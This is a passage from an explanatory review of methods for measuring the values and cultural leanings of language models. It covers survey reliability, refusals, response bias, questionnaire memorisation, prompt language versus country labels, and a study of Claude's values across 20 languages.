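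In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tried another way to make a model's answers resemble those of a population. They had six models complete a 57-item Schwartz questionnaire hundreds of times, each time in a single conversation. With plain instructions, the answers didn't resemble those of a human population. The team then told the models to answer as a person who cares about something specific, such as "obeying all rules and laws", and changed this value between conversations. The models' ranking of values then closely matched that of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, and so did the pattern of which values went together.

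This is good evidence that models have learned how values fit together in people. But the simulated respondents differed because the researchers assigned each one a value from a list. The result therefore doesn't show which values a model favours without such an instruction, or how common each value is in any country.

### How much of an answer is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much 12 models' answers to the ten cultural-map questions varied for reasons unrelated to values. For each model and question, they calculated

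noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale have a spread of 0.4 when the researcher repeats the same prompt and 0.8 when she rewords it. If the models' average answers to that question have a spread of 1, the ratio is (0.4 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.2, so the noise in a single answer is larger than the typical difference between models.

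The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs, and above 2 for 14. The highest was 5.56, for a question about abortion. Larger models didn't always give steadier answers. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did on only two.

Nguyen and Ahmad also varied the tone of the instructions. Switching from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the cultural map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, both tones moved the models towards the self-expression and secular ends of the map. Averaging over many combative wordings would therefore give a precise estimate of a model's position but would not remove this shift.

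The ratio has a weakness as a test of cultural comparisons, because its "signal" is the spread between models rather than between countries. If the noise is 0.6 and the models give similar answers, with a spread of 0.5, the ratio is again 1.2. But if the spread between countries is 2, the noise is less than a third of that spread, and a researcher may still be able to tell that a model is closer to Sweden than to Pakistan.

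Adding the two kinds of noise also overstates the total if they are independent. The spreads of 0.4 and 0.8 in the first example would combine to √(0.4² + 0.8²), or 0.89, which brings the ratio below 1. Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately used the simple sum as an upper limit. So the 49 pairs are a reason not to trust a model's exact coordinates, but they don't show that 42 per cent of the answers are meaningless.

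A low ratio, however, doesn't show that a question measures a value. A model that answered 5 to every question, however it was worded, would have no noise. Its answers would be reliable, meaning consistent, but not valid, because they wouldn't measure what the researcher intends. Nguyen and Ahmad stress that their ratio tests only reliability.

A question that looks reliable overall can also be unreliable for one model. The homosexuality question had one of the lowest typical ratios, 0.57, partly because several models always answered 10, the maximum. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its first answer in 25 of 29 other wordings, with a spread of 1.23 points.

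### Refusals

Some models won't answer certain survey questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, always refused the one about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place either model on the map because that requires answers to all ten questions.

These refusals matter more than random gaps would, because developers train models to be careful with the controversial topics on which countries differ most. Wightman and colleagues dropped the refused questions, which makes the questionnaire worse at distinguishing cultures. Haslett and colleagues instead dropped the models that refused from their main comparison, so its conclusions apply only to models willing to give opinions.

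Filling in a neutral answer is worse, since it treats a refusal as a moderate opinion. Nguyen and Ahmad did this for AceGPT's missing answer on national pride. The model landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries and not near any Middle Eastern or North African country, but that position depends on the filled-in answer.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT sometimes refused the original question, "How important is God in your life?". The typical noise-to-signal ratio was 1.45 with the new wording and 0.95 with the original. Refusals are also informative, since a user who asks the same question may get one too. Researchers should report how often models refuse, separately from the scores.

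### Small changes to the format

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared how people and models react to changes in a survey question. Meaningless alterations, such as typos, significantly changed the answers of every model tested, but not those of people.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined three assumptions behind cultural comparisons. The first is stability, that a model's answers don't depend on trivial features of the survey. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options and had the models reply with either the option's number or its full text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

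They found similar instability in a task that didn't mention values. The models rated pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, for example one individualist and one collectivist. Asking the models to give reasons before rating the letters significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did asking them to play a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, though these roles should arguably have some effect, because applicants and employers want different things from a letter.

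The second assumption is that a model that resembles a culture on a few topics will resemble it on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. This was true of both the human data and the models' answers, so the problem applies to narrow questionnaires in general. A model's answers may be similar to Swedes' answers about religion but different about hierarchy, as the answers of people from another country might be.

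The third assumption is that a prompt can steer a model into answering like people from a given country. Khan and colleagues told the models to answer like people from each of 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A prompt that software had optimised using real answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the remaining distance may not be due to poor steering, because even a real person's answers are often far from national averages.

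Khan and colleagues also showed that a single design choice, leaving out a neutral option, can create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued the lives of people from some countries more than others, based on questions that forced it to choose. When Khan and colleagues used a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

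The neutral answers don't prove that the model is impartial. It may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable reply to such a question but still favour some countries when it has to decide which of two aid projects to fund. The experiment does show that neither format alone is enough to describe the model's preferences. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods before collecting data, which would stop them from choosing the format that gives the most interesting result.

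### Do the questions work the same way for people and models?

Comparing the average scores of people and models requires measurement invariance, just as comparing countries does. Testing for it requires many respondents who differ from one another, so researchers have either given one model many invented personalities or treated each of many models as one respondent.

The early evidence comes from personality tests. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people on a questionnaire that includes opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". They scored each respondent on how far they agreed with both kinds of statement. Answering consistently gives a score of about 0, and strongly agreeing with everything gives a 4. People averaged close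 to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89 per cent of people, and the other two models scored 1.5.

The team then had each model complete a second questionnaire as 100 different characters. People's answers to this questionnaire form five groups, one for each of the main personality traits, but the models' answers did not. Sühr and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire isn't invariant between people and models. One weakness of this test is that poor descriptions of the characters could also produce strange answers. But without the characters, the models' answers varied too little for the analysis, even at higher temperatures.

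In a later position paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to human tests in general. Psychologists choose a test's items and scoring rules using data from a particular human population, so a score may not mean the same thing outside that population. A model could receive a score even if it lacks the trait the test was designed to measure.

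The paper also explains why an average in the human range is weak evidence. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every item, and half of the items are reverse-scored. Half of its answers then count as 4 and half as 2, which gives an average of 3. Human averages on one such test range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's average falls within the human range even though its answers don't depend on the content of the questions.

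Models may still have stable tendencies. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a model lacks a personality, only that a human test doesn't measure it the same way in models as in people. They want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, but say several basic problems need solving first.

### Response bias in 56 models

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used opposite statements to separate personality from response bias, which here means a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the question. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire, in which about half of the items for each trait were reversed, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people.

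Two statements about anxiety, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", each rated from 1 to 5, illustrate the method.

- trait = 3 + (first answer − second answer)/2
- bias = (first answer + second answer)/2 − 3

A person who answers 4 and 2 has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the first statement will agree less with the second, so the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive. For a correlation *r*, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + *r*)/2. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias therefore accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 per cent of that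 between models.

These figures describe differences between respondents, so they depend partly on how much the respondents differ in the trait, and they don't mean that bias makes up 80 to 90 per cent of a model's answer. Suppose that bias has a standard deviation of 0.2 in both people and models, but that the trait's standard deviation is 0.6 in people and only 0.08 in models, because developers train them all to be calm and agreeable. The same spread in bias would then account for 10 per cent of the variation in people and 86 per cent in models.

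Similarity between models is probably only part of the explanation, because many models were also more biased than people. Five of the 56 gave the same answer to every item. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, did better than the others. They were about as biased as the median person on two of the five traits and roughly twice as biased on two others.

Meyer and colleagues extended the analysis to 29 scales and tasks, most of them about risk-taking. Psychologists often judge a scale by whether its items correlate with one another. For models, this correlation was high when all the items pointed the same way and fell to about zero when half were reversed. In a study that used only unreversed items, a model's answers would therefore appear highly consistent, mainly because of bias.

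The study didn't cover values, and its results probably apply to some value surveys more than others. The Schwartz items in the European Social Survey are all worded in the same direction, so researchers can't use the study's method to measure bias in them. Centring the scores can still remove a uniform bias. Centring doesn't work for the cultural map because its questions use different scales.

Some evidence also suggests that response bias doesn't explain all the resemblance between models and Americans. A general preference for high numbers would make a model rate everything as more justifiable. But in the study by Haslett and colleagues, the models rated homosexuality as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

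### Have models memorised the questionnaires?

The standard questionnaires are widely available online, so a model's training data may include the questions, the scoring rules and articles about typical results. The model might then recognise a test and give the expected answers.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for signs of contamination in 21 models, using four English questionnaires that included a 40-item version of Schwartz's. The models nearly always identified which trait or value an item measures, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. They could also choose answers to produce a given score, with an average error of 0.45 points (only about 0.1 for GPT-5), compared with around 2 points for random answers.

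But neither skill requires memorisation. Anyone who reads "Tradition is important to him" can guess that it measures tradition, and that "very much like me" leads to a high score. A better test is whether models can reproduce the exact wording. When Han and colleagues removed the most important word from each item, the models supplied it 39 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 79 per cent. But a model could guess some of these words from the rest of the sentence.

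Han and colleagues asked models to reproduce questionnaire items given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. The average model's attempt was no closer to the real item than a short definition of the trait would be, but GPT-5's attempts were much closer. Most of the models therefore seem to have learned what these questionnaires are about without memorizing them, while some of the more advanced ones have memorized a good deal of the text.

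The study shows that models could produce a chosen profile, but it doesn't show that they do so in ordinary surveys, and it didn't test the World Values Survey. New questions reduce the risk of memorisation, but they lack the decades of human answers that make the old questions useful for comparing countries.

### Stated values and choices

A model that answers a questionnaire consistently may still act on different priorities when someone asks it for help. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire with their choices in 3,000 situations from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. In each situation, the models chose between actions that expressed different values, such as security or achievement.

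The correlation between the values in the questionnaire and those in the choices was only 0.32, but it was also low, at 0.41, for 47 people who completed both tasks. Each correlation compares just ten values, so the difference between the two means little. A weak link between stated values and choices is so far not unique to models. All 47 people were born and lived in the United States, so the link could be stronger or weaker elsewhere.

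The models' choices were more stable than their questionnaire answers. Rewording the prompt changed the questionnaire results by 9.3 per cent on average and the choices by 2.5 per cent. The ten models, five American and five Chinese, made almost identical choices overall, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. Correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

This agreement may partly come from the options, which GPT-4o and Qwen wrote. If the action that expresses benevolence is usually sensible advice and the one that expresses power is usually rude, most models will choose benevolence whatever their general priorities. The correlation of 0.99 between the people's average choices and the models' fits this explanation. Choosing from a list is also still a kind of survey, since the choice has no consequences.

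Other comparisons have found weak links. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared models' values with their ratings of actions in related situations. Didenko and colleagues report that its correlations were roughly 0.1 to 0.3, with some negative. They also cite a study that found correlations below 0.3 between models' values and their choices in a donation task.

Ratings are more informative when they concern the same situation as the choice. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 versions of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 5,144 situations in three formats. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between two responses, and wrote their own. Only 17 versions gave enough usable replies to compare ratings with choices. A typical one of these chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time,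 compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The relationship between ratings and choices passed all of the study's checks in ten of the 17.

The team also estimated how each model ranked the ten Schwartz values in each format. The typical correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and written answers, and 0.43 between ratings and written answers. It was 0.04 between a standard Schwartz questionnaire and the written answers.

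For example, GLM-4.7 gave three different results for one situation, depending on how it was tested. It gave its highest rating to a response about emotional support and financial advice, but chose a different one when comparing responses in pairs. When it wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control, so an average of the three results would not describe any of them.

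The weak correlation of 0.04 could come from poor scoring as well as from inconsistent models, because the researchers relied on software to identify the values in the written answers. Their main program found no value in almost half of the answers, and other programs often disagreed with it about individual answers. The link between ratings and choices is firmer evidence because measuring it doesn't require such a program.

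### The case for surveys

Some broad patterns hold when the model and wording change. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including those from Chinese companies, were in its self-expression half. Their average position was only 0.39 units from the position Tao and colleagues reported for earlier GPT models. This supports the general finding that models resemble people in rich, Western countries, even though a single model's coordinates may be unreliable. But both studies used the same ten questions in English, so they could share errors.

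Some models also answer very consistently. Qwen2.5-3B never had a noise-to-signal ratio above 1 on the ten questions, and GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer to most of them however the researchers worded the prompt.

Models' rankings can be more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues varied the topic of their scenarios and the model's role. They also translated the scenarios into Russian and changed the temperature for 11 of the models. The models stayed in a broadly similar order, although their scores shifted a lot. The models chose the more secular or freedom-oriented option 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57 per cent when acting on a user's behalf. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, while some mid-ranked models moved by 9 to 14 places.

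A survey could therefore support the claim that one model is more secular than another, but not that a model is 60 per cent secular. Even the ranking needs checking, because the researchers showed each scenario's two options in the same order every time. The secular or freedom-oriented option came second in at least 129 of the 225 scenarios and first in at least 12. A model that tended to choose the second option would rank high in every role and language, so response bias could help keep the ranking stable. The researchers found no substantial order effects in a pilot study, but they didn't record the pilot's size or which models it covered.

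Surveys are best used to describe what a model tells its users, which doesn't require the model to have values. People ask chatbots whether divorce is acceptable or how much children should obey their parents. If a model calls divorce justifiable in every reasonable wording of the question, users will encounter that answer too. It is harder to justify treating the answer as a sign of a deeper tendency that also shapes the model's advice, its hiring decisions or its opinions on other topics.

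### Alternatives to standard questions

The alternatives solve some of these problems but leave others in place.

| Method | Main advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Standard survey questions | Many countries have comparable human data | Models may recognise them, and format affects the answers |
| New scenarios with fixed choices | Concrete, and harder to memorise | Often no human data, and some options may simply be better advice |
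| Replies to real requests, which the model rates | Close to everyday use | The model gives an opinion about a reply instead of writing one |
| The model's own written answers | What users actually see | Results depend on who or what scores the text |
| Questions written by members of a culture | Can cover customs that outsiders miss | May test knowledge instead of values |

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire from 104 real requests, which they took from chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum and an advice column. They had GPT-4o write five different replies to each request. They then recruited 681 people online, who rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and completed a Schwartz questionnaire. If people who valued security more also identified more with a particular reply, that reply became an item for measuring security.

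This avoids relying on an expert's or a model's label for the value a text expresses, since such labels can be misleading. Han and colleagues first had GPT-4o write replies that were each meant to express a particular value, but only about 11 per cent were clearly related to that value in people's ratings. The same problem could affect the scenarios from Reddit, because benevolent people wouldn't necessarily choose the action that looks benevolent to an expert.

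The links between replies and values are uncertain, however, because only about 46 people rated each reply. Han and colleagues tested 520 replies against ten values, and 549 of the 5,200 correlations passed the threshold. If no reply were related to any value, about 4 per cent of the correlations, or roughly 220, would still have passed by chance. Up to two in five of the links could therefore be accidental. The links might also differ between countries, so researchers would need to test the questionnaire elsewhere before using it to compare cultures.

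Across 44 models, benevolence, security and self-direction ranked high, while tradition, power and achievement ranked low. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with the standard questionnaire, except that universalism ranked high and security did not. Getting similar results from such different questions suggests that the pattern isn't just an effect of wording. But people in most societies also rank benevolence high and power low, so those two rankings are weak evidence of which culture a model resembles.

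Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, reject survey statistics as a test of cultural alignment. They argue that a culture consists of what its members recognise as their own, which often has little to do with survey categories. In Portugal, for example, people of every education level enjoy fado, a traditional style of music. The paper proposes that members of a culture write the test questions without naming the country, because people rarely mention their country when they talk to a chatbot. If a model assumes a particular kind of household when someone asks what a family is, its answer shows which culture it treats as the default. Such questions can detect a bias that a survey would miss, but a model can answer every question about fado correctly and still give advice that most Portuguese people would disagree with.

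## What do prompt language and country labels change?

A Japanese woman can ask a chatbot for advice in Japanese, or she can ask in English and mention that she is from Japan. Both prompts hint at her culture, but in different ways. Writing in Japanese changes every word the model receives without stating where she lives or grew up, and the reply may draw more on text that Japanese people wrote. Adding "I am from Japan" to an English prompt names her country and leaves the other words unchanged, so the reply may draw on what English-language writers say about Japan.

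Country labels also come in two kinds. "I am from Japan" describes the user, and the model has to decide what advice suits her. "Answer as a person from Japan" is an instruction to predict what somebody else would say. A model could correctly predict that most people in a country oppose divorce and still advise a user there to leave her husband.

### Separating language from label

If a researcher compares an English prompt that names no country with a Japanese prompt that names Japan, either the language or the country label could explain a difference in the answers. To separate the two effects, she needs to test each language with and without the label. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, used this design in early 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

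The models gave advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts covered ten countries and nine languages, and the country label was a single sentence, such as "I am from India." Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The table shows the average ratings.

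| | No country label | Country label |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| Local language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

Switching the prompt to the local language lowered the average by 0.29 points, and adding a country label to the English prompt lowered it by 0.52. Doing both lowered it by 0.49, less than the 0.81 expected if the two effects added up. So once the prompt named the country, the language of the prompt made almost no difference on average.

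The top left figure is the least certain. An English prompt without a label is the same for every country, so Jeripity Venkata ran it only once for each dilemma and model, which gave 30 replies, compared with 270 for each of the other figures. The two rating models were also given the user's supposed country, which was the United States for these 30 replies, and this could have affected their ratings.

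The Nigerian results are a check on this because Nigeria's "local language" prompts were in English. Without a country label, these prompts were identical to the American ones, and the replies averaged 4.17, compared with 4.23 for the American prompts. Telling the raters that the user was Nigerian therefore seems to have made little difference. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to the prompt lowered the average to about 3.8.

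The next table gives the effects for each model. The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations and the last is in rating points. Negative numbers mean more collectivist advice.

| Model | Local language, no label | Label, in English | Local language instead of English, with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 | −0.61 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.75 | −1.21 | +0.14 |

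The label had the larger estimated effect in all three models, though for Claude neither effect was clearly different from zero. The last column tests language most cleanly because it compares prompts for the same country. Claude's advice became more collectivist in the local language, while Gemini's became more individualist. GPT-5.4's language effect was about two thirds the size of Gemini's, and the study may have been too small to detect it, although Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds only to the label. The results for Claude and Gemini are also tentative, since neither would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for testing three models.

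### The Japan reversal

Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice on each dilemma with the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale from 1 to 5. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, with the widest gap in Nigeria (1.85 points). Japan was the only exception. Its survey answers were so individualist that the models' advice was 0.43 points more collectivist. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the models having learned an old stereotype of group-minded Japan that doesn't reflect how secular and tolerant of divorce the country has become.

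This result depends heavily on the anchors. Four of Japan's ten anchors are 5, the top of the scale, so no reply to those dilemmas could be more individualist than the anchor. If those four had been 4, the gap would have shrunk from 0.43 to 0.03. As a check, Jeripity Venkata dropped the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, and the gap grew slightly, but the remaining dilemmas still included two of the four with anchors of 5.

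An average of exactly 5 is suspicious because every Japanese respondent would have had to choose the most individualist answer. The study also lists the survey's divorce question as Q45, but it is Q185 in the questionnaire, so the anchors for the two marriage dilemmas may come from a different question.

The label's effect doesn't depend on the anchors. Adding "I am from Japan" to a Japanese prompt lowered the average rating from 3.90 to 3.63, so the models gave more collectivist advice when the prompt named the user's country. It is still uncertain whether they went further than Japanese values would justify.

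### Does the local language add anything to a label?

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) asked ten models to predict answers to 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire, instead of giving advice. It used 11 languages and paired each with one country, except that Hofstede's data combine the Arab countries. The models gave 332,640 answers.

A prompt with no label was a poor baseline because the models sometimes answered as a person and sometimes as an AI. GPT-4 rated leisure time as very important in some replies, but in others it rated it as not at all important, explaining that an AI doesn't need any. The researchers left these answers out of most of their analysis and instead used prompts asking for the perspective of "a human" as the baseline without a country.

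They then checked whether the models' answers rose and fell from country to country as people's do. The table shows the average correlations for four of Hofstede's six dimensions.

| Dimension | Local language | Local language and label | English and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Achievement | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

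Prompt language alone had little effect on most dimensions, and a country label worked better in English than in the local language on all four. With only 11 countries, each correlation is imprecise, but the pattern is consistent. Even with labels, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

Liu and colleagues found a larger effect of language. Switching to the local language improved the alignment score in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons, which covered eight models, ten countries and three kinds of prompt. For China, the average score was 0.812 with a plain English prompt, 0.837 with a plain Chinese prompt, 0.836 in English with a country label, and 0.859 in Chinese with a country label. Here the two effects did add up, but they were small. On a question with four options, a gain of 0.024 means the model's answers moved about 0.07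 of a step closer to people's.

The two studies measure different things, which could explain much of their disagreement. Suppose people in three countries average 3, 5 and 7 on a question, and a model prompted in English answers 8, whichever country it is compared with. If it answers 6 in all three local languages, its average distance from people falls from 3 points to 1.7, so its alignment improves. But its answers still don't reflect the differences between the countries, which is what the correlations test. Liu and colleagues also used some newer models and had them write a percentage for every option, whereas the models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* chose one answer.

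Neither study measures the effect of language alone, because a prompt in German is also a particular translation into German. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the World Values Survey's question on "having casual sex" refers in German to frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and in Arabic to sex outside marriage. A comparison between a model and Germans is still fair if both answer the German wording, since surveys of people also rely on imperfect translations. But if the model approves of casual sex less in Arabic than in English, this may be because the Arabic question covers sex between any unmarried couple.

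*Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, acknowledges the same limit, since it used one fixed translation per language. In its audit of 1,770 translated phrases, two kinds of automatic check both flagged the same 124 (7 per cent), and 36 of those had severe problems. Researchers could also commission several independent translations into each language. If a model's answers differ as much between two Arabic versions as between Arabic and English, there is little reason to attribute the difference between Arabic and English to the language itself.

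### Answers that vary in the wrong places

A model's answers can vary a great deal between languages without reflecting the differences between the people who speak them. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini whether 13 actions, such as divorce and tax evasion, can be justified. They used the wording of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study in each language and repeated each question ten times. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of survey questionnaires completed in each language.

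The answers differed substantially between languages, but the model's answers for each country were closest to people's answers in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world were generally smaller in the model's answers than in people's, mainly because the model's answers about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex stayed in the range typical of WEIRD countries whatever the language.

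The model condemned bribery, tax evasion and fare dodging almost completely in every language, more strongly than people do. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers ranged from rejection to moderate acceptance depending on the language. An average over all 13 questions would hide these differences, because too little variation on some topics can offset too much on others.

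The larger set of questions in *LLMs and Cultural Values* shows the same mismatch. The paper measured variation between countries by dividing the standard deviation of their averages by the mean. Across the World Values Survey questions, this was 0.21 for people and 0.16 for models prompted in different languages, but the gap was much larger on some questions. For homosexuality, the figures were 0.59 for people and 0.10 for models. For the importance of knowing about science in daily life, they were 0.22 and 0.42. When the researchers instead used English prompts with country labels, the models' figure for science fell to 0.17, so most of their extra variation on that question probably came from the languages or their translations.

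### Which country is the benchmark for Spanish?

Some of this mismatch is unavoidable when language stands in for country. In the surveys that Vicario and colleagues used, twelve countries and territories in the Americas, from Mexico to Argentina, conducted every interview in Spanish. The model therefore gets the same scores for all twelve, however much their people's answers differ from one country to another. Seven countries, from Morocco to Iraq, share one set of Arabic answers. English was the only survey language in Australia and New Zealand, and interviewers also used it for 86 per cent of questionnaires in Kenya and 55 per cent in Nigeria.

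Suppose a model is asked in Spanish how justifiable divorce is and answers 7 out of 10, while the averages in two Spanish-speaking countries are 8 and 4. The model is one point stricter than the first country and three points more permissive than the second. Researchers must therefore choose a population before they can measure how close the model is to Spanish speakers. They could pool all Spanish speakers, but the largest countries would then dominate the benchmark, and the result might not describe any of the countries well.

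Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing countries where the survey used a single language. For Spanish, they still had to choose among twelve countries in their data, and picked Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. Japanese is a better test case because most of its speakers live in one country.

A country label can distinguish Mexico from Spain when a prompt in Spanish can't. This advantage doesn't depend on how well a model understands either country. The advice study partly fits the idea that labels work by identifying the country. Adding a label to a local-language prompt lowered the individualism rating by 0.53 points for Mexico and 0.40 for Nigeria, but changed it by only 0.05 or less for Germany and Russia. However, the label also lowered the rating by 0.27 points for Japan, which a model could easily guess from the language. So besides identifying a country, a label may make its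 culture seem more relevant to the question.

### Claude's values in 20 languages

All these studies used questions that researchers wrote. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, instead analysed 309,815 real conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on a plan. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

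Anthropic started from 3,307 values that it had identified in earlier conversations and grouped them into 339. Claude then marked each of these as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical analysis of which values appeared together produced four axes:

- deference or caution
- warmth or rigor
- depth or brevity
- candor or execution, where execution means giving a polished and confident answer

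Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour, politeness and praise for the user's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Arabic replies were also the most deferential and English ones the most cautious. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of how good it is.

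The models also differed. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. If conversations follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the models were the same. Their behaviour therefore overlaps a lot, and most users couldn't identify the model from one reply.

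Speakers of different languages also bring different problems to Claude, and this alone could produce a gap between languages. Suppose that in every language, Claude is warm in 60 per cent of conversations about personal troubles and 20 per cent of those about work. If half of the Hindi conversations and a tenth of the Russian ones concern personal troubles, and the rest concern work, Claude will be warm in 40 per cent of the Hindi conversations and 24 per cent of the Russian ones.

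Anthropic therefore controlled for each conversation's task and topic, and for the values the user expressed. In the example, comparing personal conversations only with other personal conversations would remove the gap. These controls make the findings on language much more credible than raw averages, but they don't rule out several other explanations.

Conversations with the same task and topic labels can still differ. Two requests for relationship advice may get the same labels even if one is about a wedding speech and the other about a violent husband. Users also differ in age, profession, region and writing style, which Anthropic lists as possible influences still to be studied. If people who use Claude in Hindi are younger than those who use it in Russian, some of the extra warmth in Hindi could be a response to their age.

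Controlling for the user's values can also remove too much. If a user became friendlier because Claude's first reply was warm, adjusting for the user's friendliness would hide part of the difference that the analysis was meant to find.

The labelling is another possible source of error. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. If it labels ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, Hindi replies will score as warmer even when a Hindi speaker would find them neutral. Anthropic tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule out such a bias.

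The four axes also capture only about 15 per cent of the variation that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder. Unlike the survey studies, this one has no human benchmark, so it can show that Claude is warmer in Hindi, but not whether Hindi speakers value warmth more or want more of it from an AI. A useful next test would be to translate the same requests into all 20 languages and have native speakers judge the replies. This would keep the task the same across languages, but the results would again depend on the translations.

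### Names and wording that look like culture

A reply can seem to fit a culture because it mentions the right foods and festivals. *LLMs and Cultural Values* asked Gemini about an ideal job from a Dutch person's perspective, and it described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". Neither detail is much evidence of what Dutch or Russian people value.

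In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details contribute. They collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, including stories and news items about people in 18 occupations. From the stories and news items, they extracted 4,562 cultural markers, such as apple pie, the Latin Quarter and the Moon Festival. Another model rated how relevant each marker was to the culture associated with each language. On average, it rated the markers from each language's texts as most relevant to that language's culture.

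The team then trained a classifier to identify which language a marker came from, and removed clues in two steps.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original marker | 99.1% |
| Its English translation | 72.1% |
| The translation with names masked | 55.8% |
| Guessing at random | 33.3% |

The classifier's result on the original text is unsurprising, since Chinese characters reveal the language. After translation and masking, the classifier kept only about a third of its advantage over guessing. Auditors who tested only the original text could therefore mistake differences in language for differences in culture.

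The remaining third may reflect real differences in content, such as which dishes or customs the models chose, but some of it could come from unusual phrasing that survived translation. Masking may also remove real cultural content, since the name of a festival can be part of that content. The test covers only the 6.6 per cent of stories and news items that contained a marker, and most markers were things like places and food rather than values.

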